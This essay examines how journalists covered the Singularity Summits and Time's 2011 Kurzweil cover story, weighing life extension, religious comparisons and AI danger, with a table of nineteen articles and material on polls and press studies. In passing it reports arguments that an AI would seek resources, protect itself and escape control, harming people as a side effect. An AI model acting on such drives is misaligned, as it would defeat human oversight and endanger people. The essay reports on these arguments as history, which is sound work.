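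Grossman asked readers to take the idea seriously, calling the singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth" and no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The comparison is generous to Kurzweil, since anyone can check weather forecasters' record daily, while the singularity would happen only once. Grossman also admitted that the idea set off an "intellectual gag reflex", but he asked readers to suppress it long enough to consider the argument, which few reporters had asked of a general audience.

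### Davos, a UFO convention and a cure for old age

Grossman described the 2010 Summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". Davos is the Swiss resort where political and business leaders meet every year. An android chatted with visitors, and supporters of seasteading, which means founding self-governing floating communities in international waters, handed out pamphlets. The speakers included an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the magician James Randi, who made a career of exposing frauds.

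He wrote that life extension was the most talked-about topic after AI, and he gave it six consecutive paragraphs, about 700 words and almost exactly a seventh of the article. The programme supports his judgement, since three of the 21 talks and panels that MIRI lists for 2010 concerned ageing, death or regeneration, which is also a seventh.

The first scientific result Grossman reported came from Harvard Medical School. Each time a cell divides, the segments of DNA at the ends of its chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter, and a cell that runs out of them stops dividing and dies. The enzyme telomerase reverses the shortening. The researchers gave it to mice with age-related degeneration, and the damage went away. Grossman wrote that the mice "got younger". He also mentioned that telomerase helps cancer cells live so long, but he did not ask whether a treatment based on it might help tumours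 too.

Grossman then turned to Aubrey de Grey, who divides the damage of ageing into seven kinds and hopes to repair each one periodically, as the owner of a vintage car replaces worn parts. De Grey is not on MIRI's list of speakers for 2010, so Grossman had gone beyond that list to fill out the subject.

Kurzweil's reasons were more personal. His father died of heart disease at 58, and Kurzweil developed diabetes at 35. At 62, he took up to 200 pills and supplements a day and estimated that his body was about twenty years younger. Grossman repeated this estimate without testing it, although Carl Zimmer had checked some of Kurzweil's medical advice against large studies a few months earlier. Grossman did explain clearly that Kurzweil expected the pills to keep him alive only until superintelligent machines could take over the problem, a plan Grossman called "an attempted handoff".

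Kurzweil told him that audiences resisted this part more than the exponential curves. People could accept computers becoming smarter than they were, but they had invested effort in philosophies of life and death, and "that's the major reason we have religion". Kurzweil was treating religion as a competing comfort for the fear of death. Critics who compared his forecasts with the Rapture saw the same overlap.

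### What the sceptics doubted

Grossman used the word "Rapture" once, when he wrote that many people thought the singularity was nonsense, a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture told by someone who made a living from outrageous claims. In the next sentence he turned to "the serious critics", most of whom asked whether a computer could ever be truly intelligent. He presented the comparison as other people's opinion and implied that it was not a serious objection.

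Grossman gave the serious critics more space. He wrote that AI programs in 2011 could play chess or interpret search queries, but none could "make conversation at parties". Dennis Bray, a biologist who spoke at the Summit, argued that parts of a living cell can take on far more states than parts of a circuit, so a cell can store almost unlimited information about its past and present conditions. In reply, Kurzweil challenged biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model.

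Bray's argument shows that a cell would be hard to copy, but not that a machine must copy cells to think. Engineers have since built machines that converse fluently without simulating the chemistry of neurons. The sceptics' main objection has held up less well than Kurzweil's forecast about machines. But his forecasts about brains have done badly. He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s, and they have not. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had simulated about 10,000 neurons from a rat, hoped for a complete virtual human brain within ten years. Even Kurzweil doubted him, pointing out that somebody would still have to educate such a brain and nobody knew how long that would take.

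Grossman also asked whether a computer that passed for human would be conscious and how anyone would know, whether a person scanned into a computer would still be the same person, and who would decide who gets to be immortal. Most of these questions arise only if the machines are harmless enough for people to enjoy the results.

### A hundred words on danger

The article's one paragraph on the danger of AI comes after the puzzles and is 102 words long. It is the only place where Grossman explained why the Summits' organisers existed. He wrote that one of the Singularity Institute's goals was to make sure "that the AI is friendly". The danger otherwise appears only in a ten-word sentence near the beginning, in which the computers might "turn on humanity and annihilate us", and in an 84-word paragraph on why Kurzweil opposed bans. The three passages total about 200 words, or 4 percent of the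 article. The six paragraphs on life extension are three and a half times as long, and Grossman returned to immortality several times afterwards.

Grossman acknowledged the danger, writing that anyone could see that bringing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere was "a basic Darwinian error". The analogy is vivid, but it doesn't explain why a machine would compete with us. Animals compete because evolution shaped them to survive and breed, and nobody need build a machine that way. Steve Omohundro had offered an explanation at the 2007 Summit, where he argued that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources to pursue it. Grossman wrote instead that the machine "might not feel like competing with us", which treats competition as a matter of mood.

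In the next paragraph, Kurzweil responded to the risk by arguing that only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban, and that a ban would drive the technology underground, where responsible scientists could not get the tools to "create the defenses". This argument is reasonable for a technology such as engineered germs, because defenders may have time to respond to an outbreak. But Anna Salamon of the Institute had argued in 2009 that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had begun. If she was right, defences built afterwards would come too late, and the useful work would be the research on friendly AI that Grossman had just mentioned.

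The cover story did not name Salamon, Michael Vassar or Eliezer Yudkowsky, although Vassar and Yudkowsky spoke at the 2010 Summit. It also did not name the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were on the programme too. It quoted Good on the intelligence explosion but ended the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before his condition that the machine be docile. The 2007 Slashdot post had ended the quotation at the same point.

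The Institute bears some of the blame, because none of the talk titles in MIRI's 2010 list refers to a danger. Yudkowsky's talk was called "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", and the only title that mentions friendly AI was for a talk by David Hanson, who makes lifelike robot faces. A reporter who followed the talks closely could have left with little idea of what worried the hosts. But the worry was not hard to find, since Vassar had told The Independent at that year's reception that robots might kill everyone.

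### The cover and the text

The cover line made a stronger claim than Grossman's article. In the article, 2045 is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and the figure given with it measures machine intelligence. Grossman wrote that Kurzweil and many other Singularitarians "take seriously the proposition" that many people alive in 2011 would end up "functionally immortal", but he didn't say this would happen in 2045. He also gave no year when he later described a future in which people die only by choice. The editors dropped the attribution and the doubt, and tied immortality to 2045. The subheading in Time's list of contents, about the moment "when humans and machines merge", was closer to the article.

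The text did contain some religious language. Grossman wrote of "intergalactic godlings" and of people who might approach "immortality, omniscience and omnipotence". He summed up Kurzweil's future with "Death loses its sting once and for all", an echo of St Paul. His tone was light, but readers who had seen the cover first were likely to take these phrases as confirming it.

### Respect, and complaints from both sides

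Some of the warmest responses came from people who knew the subject. In Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, Ronald Bailey wrote that he was "mildly startled" to find the topic in "stodgy old Time magazine". He called the article "pretty respectful" and said it focused mostly on Kurzweil and de Grey. None of the passages he quoted dealt with danger, though he linked to his own report on whether robot overlords would be friendly. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, also praised the "generally favorable coverage" in *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology*. Grossman had treated nanotechnology as part of the same hopeful future.

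The LessWrong readers were closer to the Institute, and most of them were pleased. One thought the article "almost too positive" and was glad to see the Institute and Friendly AI in a serious mainstream magazine. That reader regretted the cover but supposed that the editors "couldn't pass up the prophecy-of-immortality angle". Another objected that Grossman had reported Kurzweil's hope of reviving his dead father without explaining how it could work or how likely Kurzweil thought it was.

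On the day the article came out, The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) criticized it for leaving out the danger. The writer found the article articulate but said it offered nothing new to people who had been paying attention. The writer also said Grossman had not explored "the pessimist view", probably because it was frightening and he wanted to inspire. The writer named Vassar as a leading pessimist and said he feared a machine that would enslave humans and use their brains for computing, as in *The Matrix*. The complaint was fair, but this account of Vassar's view was wrong. Salamon had warned that machines might destroy people as a side effect of pursuing unrelated goals, and such machines would have no reason to enslave anyone.

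Shorter versions left out more of the danger. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the story to five predictions, two of them about escaping or reversing death. It gave the danger one sentence, about robots that might turn on people "in a Terminator-style twist". It also said that people alive in 2045 would become functionally immortal and that Singularitarians believed this, whereas TIME's story had said only that they took the idea seriously. Richard Stengel, Time's managing editor, discussed the story on MSNBC that week (Press and Appearances, *How near is the Singularity?*, 2011). He admitted that it was "a little alarmist" but went on to describe a "cyborgian era" in which brain implants improve people's memory.

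Time (2011) printed ten letters about the story in its issue of 14 March, and none of them raised the possibility that machines might turn on people. Readers wrote about the soul, overpopulation and whether anyone should want to live for ever. A reader in Dublin was angry that the magazine had wasted his time "on magic". A cheerful letter from Scotland came closest to the Institute's concern, hoping that somebody could "program some humility into the superintelligent computer". Editors choose which letters to print, so these ten are weak evidence of what readers in general thought, but their emphasis is similar to the article's.

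Religious writers also responded to the promise of immortality. *Of human value*, a Catholic News Agency column, traced the phrase "Death loses its sting" to St Paul and called the singularity the latest form of a recurrent blasphemy, that man will one day be greater than God. It also argued that humans think and computers only compute, so in their 1997 match Garry Kasparov was playing chess and Deep Blue was not. That may be true, but Deep Blue won, and a machine could be dangerous without understanding what winning means.

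Smith (2011), a consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, quoted Grossman's passage about the handoff and replied, "Maybe pigs will fly." In May, the day before the date some Christians had announced for the Second Coming, a blogger in First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) quoted the same passage and asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". The blogger's first point was that both events would happen at a specific moment, a likeness that Time's cover had made easy to see by naming a year. In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Robert Geraci, the scholar of Apocalyptic AI, cited the phrase "serious hypothesis" as a sign that Kurzweil, once "listed among the fringe", had become "a legitimate prophet".

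Bill Bornschein, a teacher, saw Time's cover story in a bookshop beside one from The Atlantic, whose editors promised to explain why machines would never beat the human mind. In *Welcome To the Machine*, Bornschein (2011) called Grossman's article "celebratory" and The Atlantic's anxious. The anxiety was about people losing the Turing test, which would hurt their pride. Neither magazine put the risk that machines might seriously harm people on its cover.

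### What was new in Time

Much of the material in Time's story was already familiar. Center for Genetics and Society's *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?* listed features in Wired in 2008, Newsweek in 2009 and The New York Times in 2010, and dismissed the subject as "a kind of techno-porn" that distracted people from present problems. The Times had already reported that Kurzweil hoped to live for centuries and bring back his father. *I, Robot*, a profile in Kurzweil's press archive, Press and Appearances, that seems to be Newsweek's, includes the 2045 date and his 150 daily pills. Its writer also described the fear more starkly than Grossman did, reporting that some futurists thought people would end up as the machines' pets or food, while Kurzweil swore that the machines would love people as their ancestors.

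Grossman's main contribution was to give the singularity serious treatment on the cover of a magazine sold around the world. Big Think's writer recalled that little more than a year earlier, GQ had advertised the singularity on its cover, under a picture of Rihanna, with the words "Now Things Get Really Freaky". Grossman also distinguished Singularity University from the Singularity Institute, which many reporters failed to do. Unlike The New York Times, he named the Institute and stated its aim, but he gave this essential fact only a single sentence, more than halfway through the article.

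Time covered Kurzweil again in October 2013, in a piece by Grossman for a special issue on genius. *The next age of reason* (Press and Appearances, 2013) advertised the piece with the words "humanity's immortal future" and likened it to Grossman's 2011 story.

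## Was the coverage mocking, credulous or fair?

While the Summits were running, some critics complained that reporters believed Kurzweil too readily, and others complained that reporters made a serious subject look like a religion. Nineteen articles that previewed, reported on or described a Summit allow a rough test of both complaints.

The table below records how each article treated AI danger, life extension, and comparisons of the singularity, its advocates or the Summits to religion. "Explains" means that the writer gave the Singularity Institute's reason for worrying about AI, which was that a machine far cleverer than people could harm them simply by pursuing different goals. "Mentions" covers any lesser treatment of AI danger, from a joke about the *Terminator* films to a paragraph on Friendly AI. "Discusses" means that the article spent more than a sentence or two on life extension,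 which here includes uploading a mind to escape death. The last column separates writers who made the religious comparison themselves from those who reported somebody else's.

Wendy Grossman (2008) was the first reporter to make the comparison herself, in *Will machines outsmart man?*, a Guardian report on the San Jose Summit. She wrote that Kurzweil's forecast might be true or might be "an unfalsifiable matter of faith", and gave this as the reason for the nickname "the Rapture for nerds". That charge is weak, because Kurzweil gives dates and a dated forecast can fail. Her better argument was that if a superhuman intelligence could cure every illness, the singularity would promise endless life to anyone still alive when it came, and the speakers offering dates were about 60. She thought this hope, together with the idea that technology can solve every problem, gave the Summit "the feel of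 a religious movement". Some of the religious language came from speakers such as Nova Spivack, an internet entrepreneur, who quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it outgrows human comprehension. Grossman did not name the Singularity Institute or report its warning.

The rows follow the order of the Summits, so Zimmer (2010) is listed with the other coverage of the 2009 Summit, although the article appeared in Scientific American fourteen months after the event.

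| Summit | Published | Writer or outlet | AI danger | Life extension | Religious comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | May 2006 | Taylor, CNNMoney | No | Discusses | None |
| 2007 | 7 Sept 2007 | Abate, San Francisco Chronicle | Mentions | No | None |
| 2007 | 9 Sept 2007 | AP | Mentions | No | Others' words |
| 2007 | 11 Sept 2007 | Bailey, Reason | Explains | Mentions | None |
| 2008 | Oct 2008 | Singh, Metro Silicon Valley | Mentions | Mentions | None |
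| 2008 | Autumn 2008 | Arrison, TechNewsWorld | Mentions | Mentions | Others' words |
| 2008 | 6 Nov 2008 | Wendy Grossman, The Guardian | No | Discusses | Own voice |
| 2009 | Oct 2009 | Fox, Popular Science | Explains | No | Own voice |
| 2009 | 5 Oct 2009 | Derene, Popular Mechanics | Mentions | Mentions | Own voice |
| 2009 | 6 Oct 2009 | Bailey, Reason | Explains | Discusses | None |
| 2009 | 12 Oct 2009 | Myers, Forbes | Mentions | Mentions | Own voice |
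| 2009 | 12 Oct 2009 | Koski, Scienceline | Mentions | Mentions | None |
| 2009 | 2009 | Yale Daily News | Mentions | Discusses | Own voice |
| 2009 | 22 Dec 2010 | Zimmer, Scientific American | Mentions | Discusses | Own voice |
| 2010 | 2010 | The Independent | Mentions | Discusses | Others' words |
| 2010 | Feb 2011 | Lev Grossman, Time | Mentions | Discusses | Others' words |
| 2011 | After Oct 2011 | Shermer, Scientific American | Mentions | Discusses | Own voice |
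| 2012 | 2012 | Azhar, Mic | Mentions | Discusses | None |
| 2012 | 2012 | The Verge | Mentions | – | Own voice |

Three of the nineteen articles explained the danger, two of them by Bailey. Fourteen mentioned it and two left it out. Nine discussed life extension, six mentioned it and three left it out. The Verge's report is marked with a dash because its reposted excerpts leave this point open. Eight articles made a religious comparison in the writer's own voice, four reported somebody else's, and seven had none.

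The tone changed in 2009. Of the seven articles on the first three Summits, one made the religious comparison in the writer's own voice and two discussed life extension. Of the twelve on the last four, seven made the comparison themselves and seven discussed life extension. Explanations of danger remained rare, appearing in one article in the first group and two in the second.

Religious language does not seem to have kept writers from explaining the danger. One of the eight who used it in their own voice did so, compared with two of the other eleven, a negligible difference with numbers this small. Most reporters left out the Institute's argument whether or not they joked about the Rapture.

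Some of these judgements could go the other way. In 2007 Abate called Kurzweil's book "the unofficial bible of this movement", which is not counted here as a religious comparison because people call all sorts of handbooks bibles. Counting it would give the first group two such articles out of seven. Among the "mentions", AP's story comes closest to an explanation, but Wohlsen did not tell readers why a machine would turn hostile.

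### What the table leaves out

These are the articles that people can still read, not a random sample. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, wrote that more than 40 media outlets attended that year's event. The table has three articles for 2007, one of which Abate wrote before the event. For 2006 it has only a business column, partly because the Center for Genetics and Society reposted only the opening of Abate's preview. Newspapers may not have published much else that year. In *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, written just after the event, Fight Aging! found plenty of blog posts but complained that the mainstream media were "still at the stage of typing up notes". A reading list in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006) also consists largely of blogs, one of them by Kurzweil's publicist. For 2011 the table has only Shermer, although PhysOrg also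 ran a long and respectful report.

Participants also influenced which coverage survived. Copies of Myers's and Zimmer's articles are on the website of the Synthetic Neurobiology Group at MIT, whose leader, Ed Boyden, spoke at the 2009 Summit and appears in both. People tend to keep articles that treat them well or at some length, so short mocking items are probably missing. Omohundro quoted one such item with amusement. In it, Chris Matyszczyk of the technology site ZDNet described him as a brave man in "an expensive leather jacket" who wanted to design a robot "that does no evil", although Omohundro's talk had been a warning.

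The New Atlantis's live posts from 2009 are not included because they are a running commentary by a declared opponent of transhumanism. They would add another religious comparison made by the writer himself. Fox took his explanation of the danger from Anna Salamon's opening talk, which The New Atlantis's blogger thought "fairly standard" and "not of particular note". That evening the blogger recommended Fox's post on the talk as "great".

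The table counts each text once, however often it appeared. Outlets ran AP's 2007 story under very different headlines. PhysOrg's was neutral, while Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans* and China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) presented the same report as a warning. The count also gives a student magazine the same weight as AP or Time, which probably reached far more readers than any of the others. Both attributed the religious comparison to unnamed critics.

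Myers's row covers three texts that share whole sentences: Myers's article, the preview that compared the singularity with the Rapture, and *Man vs. Machine* (2009), a report for the culture site Flavorwire. The Flavorwire report repeats the jellyfish quotation and ends almost as Myers's article does, but it has no sceptical computer scientist and tells readers flatly that "One day we will be able to live forever." It also turns de Grey's "Methuselarity", a stage of medical progress, into a kind of fly. The writer was evidently both mocking and credulous, asking whether the speakers were the product of "too many bong rips and sci-fi novels" or early prophets, and deciding that they were more likely prophets.

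### Complaints that reporters were credulous

The harshest complaint that the coverage was credulous concerned Ashlee Vance's June 2010 article in The New York Times, which is not in the table because its subject was Singularity University. John Horgan, on a Scientific American blog, called it an "enormous puff piece" and a "pro-Kurzweil press release". Vance had pointed to the believers' intelligence. Horgan replied that he also knew smart Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

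Horgan then tested one of Kurzweil's claims, which Vance's critics seldom did. Kurzweil had argued that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. Among other evidence, he cited reports the Times had published at about the same time, including one that the human genome had brought medicine almost none of the promised benefits in ten years. This is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates for conquering disease, but not to doubt the warnings about AI.

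Horgan also wrote that all predictions of the singularity "entail superintelligence and immortality", which is untrue of Good's and Vinge's. Although he had debated Kurzweil at a Summit, he described the subject much as the reporters he criticized did. He wrote that the sceptic Jonathan Huebner, whom Vance had included, "sounds as kooky as Kurzweil".

The New Atlantis largely agreed with Horgan and called the article "pretty credulous and uninformative". Its writer thought the piece notable mainly for appearing at such length in the Times, and reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard were excited by that alone. Yet the passages the writer picked out are hardly promotional. In one, a Singularity University lecturer describes a home robot that is supposed to collect his pizza from the delivery person, and admits that he gets the pizza "about a third of the time". The Daily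 Grail reproduced another passage, in which the reporter, rather than a source, says the singularity offers a "quasi-religious answer to the Fountain of Youth".

The table does not measure credulity, but most of the nineteen writers either printed an objection to the forecasts or raised one. The complaint that coverage was credulous best fits Taylor's 2006 business column. It partly fits Time's cover story, in which Lev Grossman gave space to the sceptics but took Kurzweil's medical claims about himself on trust. It is mostly wrong about the 2009 coverage. Derene thought the speakers underestimated the difficulty, and Fox wrote that Kurzweil had not convinced him that anyone knew what would happen once computers matched the brain.

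### Complaints that reporters were narrow, or made it a religion

Singularity University made a different complaint about the Times article on the day it appeared. The school's director, Salim Ismael (2010), accepted in *The New York Times explained* that the report was accurate but thought its "narrow focus" would lead readers away from the school's purpose of applying new technology to global problems. He wrote that students would spend their first week on home energy, clean water, food production and waste, and that the curriculum gave significant time to the risks of accelerating technologies. He argued that even someone who thought such changes improbable should want a place to study them, because the effects would be so large.

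Staff of the Singularity Institute could have made that last argument in the same words, although Ismael's examples of risk were the Gulf oil spill and the financial crisis, not AI. The table can't be used to test his claim about his own school, but it does support a similar complaint about coverage of the Summits, that reporters dwelt on one hope and neglected the hosts' main concern, the danger of AI. Three times as many articles discussed life extension as explained that danger. The Next Web's writer came close to making this complaint about Time in 2011, but few other critics of the press raised it.

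At the 2008 Summit, John Heylin, the editor of a gadget site, asked Kurzweil whether the singularity had become a religious movement within science. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a post in his press archive, Kurzweil granted that some people were looking for a rapture and that some of the ideas resembled religious ones, since both concern "transcending our limitations". But he said the idea came from more than thirty years of research on technology trends, not from religion. His answer was milder than most Singularitarians', and a reporter could have quoted it either to support the religious comparison or to reject it.

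Four years later, LessWrong readers complained that The Verge had tied them to religion through a single newcomer's remark about Kurzweil's "Jesus moment". A reporter may fairly quote a visitor, but the readers had a stronger case against the headline, which used the phrase "Rapture of the nerds" and which everybody would see before reading about the Institute.

The table supports their complaint for 2009, when five of the seven articles made the comparison in the writer's own voice, and for the two later Summits, when two of three did. It does not support the complaint for 2010, when both writers left the comparison to other people. The complaint would also have been unfair in 2007, when Bailey and Abate made no such comparison, Wohlsen reported the jokes as jokes, and Omohundro called Bailey's article "thoughtful". The organisers had less excuse for complaining by 2009, because they were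 advertising life extension themselves.

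## Did the coverage change how the public saw AI risk?

The LessWrong readers who complained about The Verge's 2012 report feared that it would make others see them as a religion. Their complaint implies that people dismissed AI risk (the concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe) because they heard about it alongside immortality and Ray Kurzweil.

Reporters certainly put life extension and AI risk together. Of nineteen articles on the Summits, nine discussed life extension at some length and three explained why the Singularity Institute was afraid of AI. But for this coverage to have changed how the public saw AI risk, many people must have read such articles and taken the warning about AI and the promise of longer life for parts of one belief. It must also be true that these people would have worried about AI if they had heard of the danger elsewhere. There is decent evidence that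 some people confused the two, a little evidence of how many had heard of any of this, and none about what they would otherwise have believed.

### One word, one stage, one spokesman

The word "singularity" could refer to a hope or a fear about AI, so the word alone did not make clear which one a speaker meant. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) sorted newspaper paragraphs about AI by the hopes and fears in them, with separate categories for a hopeful and a fearful singularity. Their example of the hopeful kind was immortality, and their example of the fearful kind was humans being "replaced or killed".

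At the Summits, the same reporters heard Aubrey de Grey speak on ageing and Anna Salamon on runaway machines. At least one of them, Hamdan Azhar, merged the speakers' views into a single optimistic forecast. Whether his readers did the same is unknown.

The best evidence concerns the shared spokesman and comes from John Horgan, a science writer who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit and interviewed Yudkowsky that year for the video site Bloggingheads.tv. Years later, introducing a second interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the first had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky "was a disciple of Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil". Horgan made this mistake while preparing to interview Yudkowsky, and he knew the subject far better than most people who bought Time or read an AP story. They could easily have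 made it too.

This time Horgan asked how the two men differed, and Yudkowsky gave him eleven points. He said AI is a software problem, so nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will arrive. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from people merging with machines. He argued that engineers could not begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton until a century after the first cars, and that a car would still be faster. He did not think outcomes would be good by default. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had become "a suitcase word with too many mutually incompatible meanings".

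Yet the second interview also counts against the claim. Horgan now knew that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower", but he still introduced him as a clever person with preposterous beliefs, alongside a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. He also asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Correcting the mistake had made Horgan friendlier but had not convinced him. His first impression may have lasted, but it is at least as likely that he would have rejected the argument whoever had made it.

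Headlines probably spread the association furthest, because even people who don't read the article see them. Time promised immortality on its cover, but the story inside gave danger about 4 percent of its space. Headlines could also frighten people. Fox News headlined AP's 2007 report with the words "Scientists Fear", and two years later The New York Times ran a front-page headline with the same message.

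### The scientists at Asilomar

One way to test the claim is to look at an article about losing control of AI that had nothing to do with the Institute. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), by the reporter John Markoff, comes close. The New York Times published it a little over two months before that year's Summit. It covered a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, which had met in private at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The organisers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of moving genes between organisms, and that meeting led to safety guidelines.

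The panel was made up of highly respected AI researchers. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, 19 of whom went to the meeting. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose robot cars had impressed CNNMoney's columnist after the first Summit.

Markoff began with the danger, writing that the scientists were debating whether to limit research that "might lead to loss of human control" over computer systems. His examples were mostly near-term, such as drones that were nearly able to kill without a human operator, computer viruses that nobody could eradicate, and criminals using synthetic speech to impersonate people. He then summarized Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and Vinge's prediction that the human era would end. He added that Kurzweil and others promised "huge advances in life extension and wealth creation".

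The religious comparison came from the panel's organiser, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told Markoff, and he thought that their ideas resonated with "the same idea of the Rapture". The article therefore mentioned Kurzweil, longer life and the Rapture without mentioning a Summit. This spoils the comparison between the Times and Time, because readers of the Times saw the danger presented alongside much the same subjects as readers of Time did later. It also means that an eminent scientist had already made a similar religious comparison when reporters wrote about prophets that October.

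Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, placed Kurzweil's writings at the utopian end of popular opinion and people who feared the "rise of intelligent machines" at the other. They attributed this fear to novels and films. The Institute's position fits neither description, since its staff were frightened by an argument of Good's. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, including Good's, but were sceptical about the idea, about a "coming singularity" and about any large-scale loss of control. Some of them wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly. The group also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

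That advice may have mattered more than any joke. A reader in 2009 who wondered whether to worry could learn from the Times that leading researchers had met, considered superintelligence and mostly discounted it. The chairs did not explain this scepticism in their interim report, but they contrasted AI with the fast-moving genetics of 1975 and wrote that AI scientists spoke openly of progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

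The report also hints that publicity for Kurzweil helped the subject. Some panelists thought non-experts had begun to see the matter as urgent, and the chairs cited his book and its forthcoming film as an example. Horvitz likewise told Markoff that he had felt AAAI would have to make some statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". Kurzweil's fame was thus one reason mainstream scientists discussed loss of control at all, though they did so largely to reassure people. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished the document in a scholarly book as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and an accompanying commentary had the same cheerful tone. Its writer thought talk of the singularity was "only in part about avoiding disaster" and that people would join in "mostly for happy reasons".

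### How readers took Markoff's report

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, wrote on his blog that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". He then described a conversation with one of them, his colleague David McAllester, who thought the singularity would definitely come, possibly within a couple of decades. McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. This is Yudkowsky's version of the idea, and Fortnow did not mention living for ever in his account of the conversation. Fortnow rejected the idea because he believed that people think in ways that computers never can.

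The article also reached Slashdot, where the reader Strudelkugel, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, singled out Horvitz's sentence about the Rapture as "the money quote". But several of the highly rated sceptics among the 652 comments gave other reasons for doubt. One wrote that scientists watch too many movies. Another saw no advance in machine intelligence that should worry anyone, except people whose jobs took very little intelligence.

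The most careful of these sceptics argued that an AI would have no reason to protect itself, because its owners could copy its code for free, it would exist to do what people wanted, and being off would mean nothing to it. This is a serious objection to the Institute's argument, though Steve Omohundro had answered it at the 2007 Summit by arguing that AIs would tend to protect themselves. Another Slashdot reader independently reached a view similar to the Institute's, asking, "When you exterminate the rodents in your house, do you call it war?"

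The commenters were a handful of computer enthusiasts, and other enthusiasts' votes pushed their comments to the top. The comments still show that people could dismiss or accept the danger of AI without considering Kurzweil's vitamins.

### What the surveys asked

No survey from the years of the Summits seems to have asked the public about the singularity or whether AI might threaten humanity. In 2016, Fast and Horvitz described opinion polls on AI as recent and cited two, from 2015 and 2016. Without earlier polls on these questions, nobody can compare what the public thought before and after Time's cover.

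The closest evidence is Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010), a telephone survey of 1,546 American adults conducted with Smithsonian magazine in April 2010. Pew asked about a world war, nuclear terrorism, an energy crisis and a warming planet. Its science and technology questions covered cloning, bionic limbs and landings on Mars, but not dangerous machines. Pew did ask about the ability of computers, and 81 percent thought that by 2050 a computer would definitely or probably converse just like a human.

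In a Pew survey, four in five Americans accepted a version of Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test that allowed twenty more years to achieve it. This counts against the idea that ridicule of Kurzweil had taught the public to scoff at his forecasts. Experts at the time were more pessimistic than the public about AI's progress. But Pew did not ask whether AI could be dangerous, and people can believe that a computer will talk without believing that it could be dangerous.

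Pew Research Center (2013) asked 2,012 adults about treatments that might extend life by decades, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Only 7 percent had heard or read a lot about the subject, 38 percent had heard a little, and 54 percent had heard nothing. According to Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the idea for the survey dated from the summer of 2010, when The New York Times ran its long article on Singularity University. Pew saw life extension as an emerging issue worth measuring early.

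These figures considerably weaken the claim that an association with immortality discredited AI risk. Two years after Time put immortality on its cover, more than half of Americans said they had heard nothing about radically longer lives. People who had never heard of that idea can't have rejected AI risk because of it. Some may have forgotten the cover or not connected Kurzweil's promises with medicine, but any harm to the reputation of AI risk must still have been concentrated in a minority.

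The makeup of that minority might still have mattered, because editors, donors and scientists were more likely to have read the articles. Some advocates have been particularly worried by scepticism among experts. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scepticism about science, and hoped his proposed remedies would work at least on AI researchers.

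### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz made the largest measurement of press coverage. They collected more than three million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, then marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

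A paragraph needed only one tick to count. When the researchers tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught didn't belong there. Requiring two ticks would have removed these errors but missed about 40 percent of the real cases. They accepted the looser rule because some concerns were rare, such as loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years.

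The number of articles mentioning AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. To check whether this held outside the newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The share of posts about loss of control followed a similar path.

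Journalists and readers discussed the subject more, though one might expect them to have avoided it if the Summits had made it ridiculous. "Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" does not establish why interest in AI rose in 2009, but notes that the rise followed Markoff's front-page story and a revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, is not a neutral source on this point, since he had organised the meeting in Markoff's story. The data also don't show whether writers took the concerns seriously. Workers marked only whether a concern was present in a paragraph, so a joke about Skynet could count as much as a sober warning.

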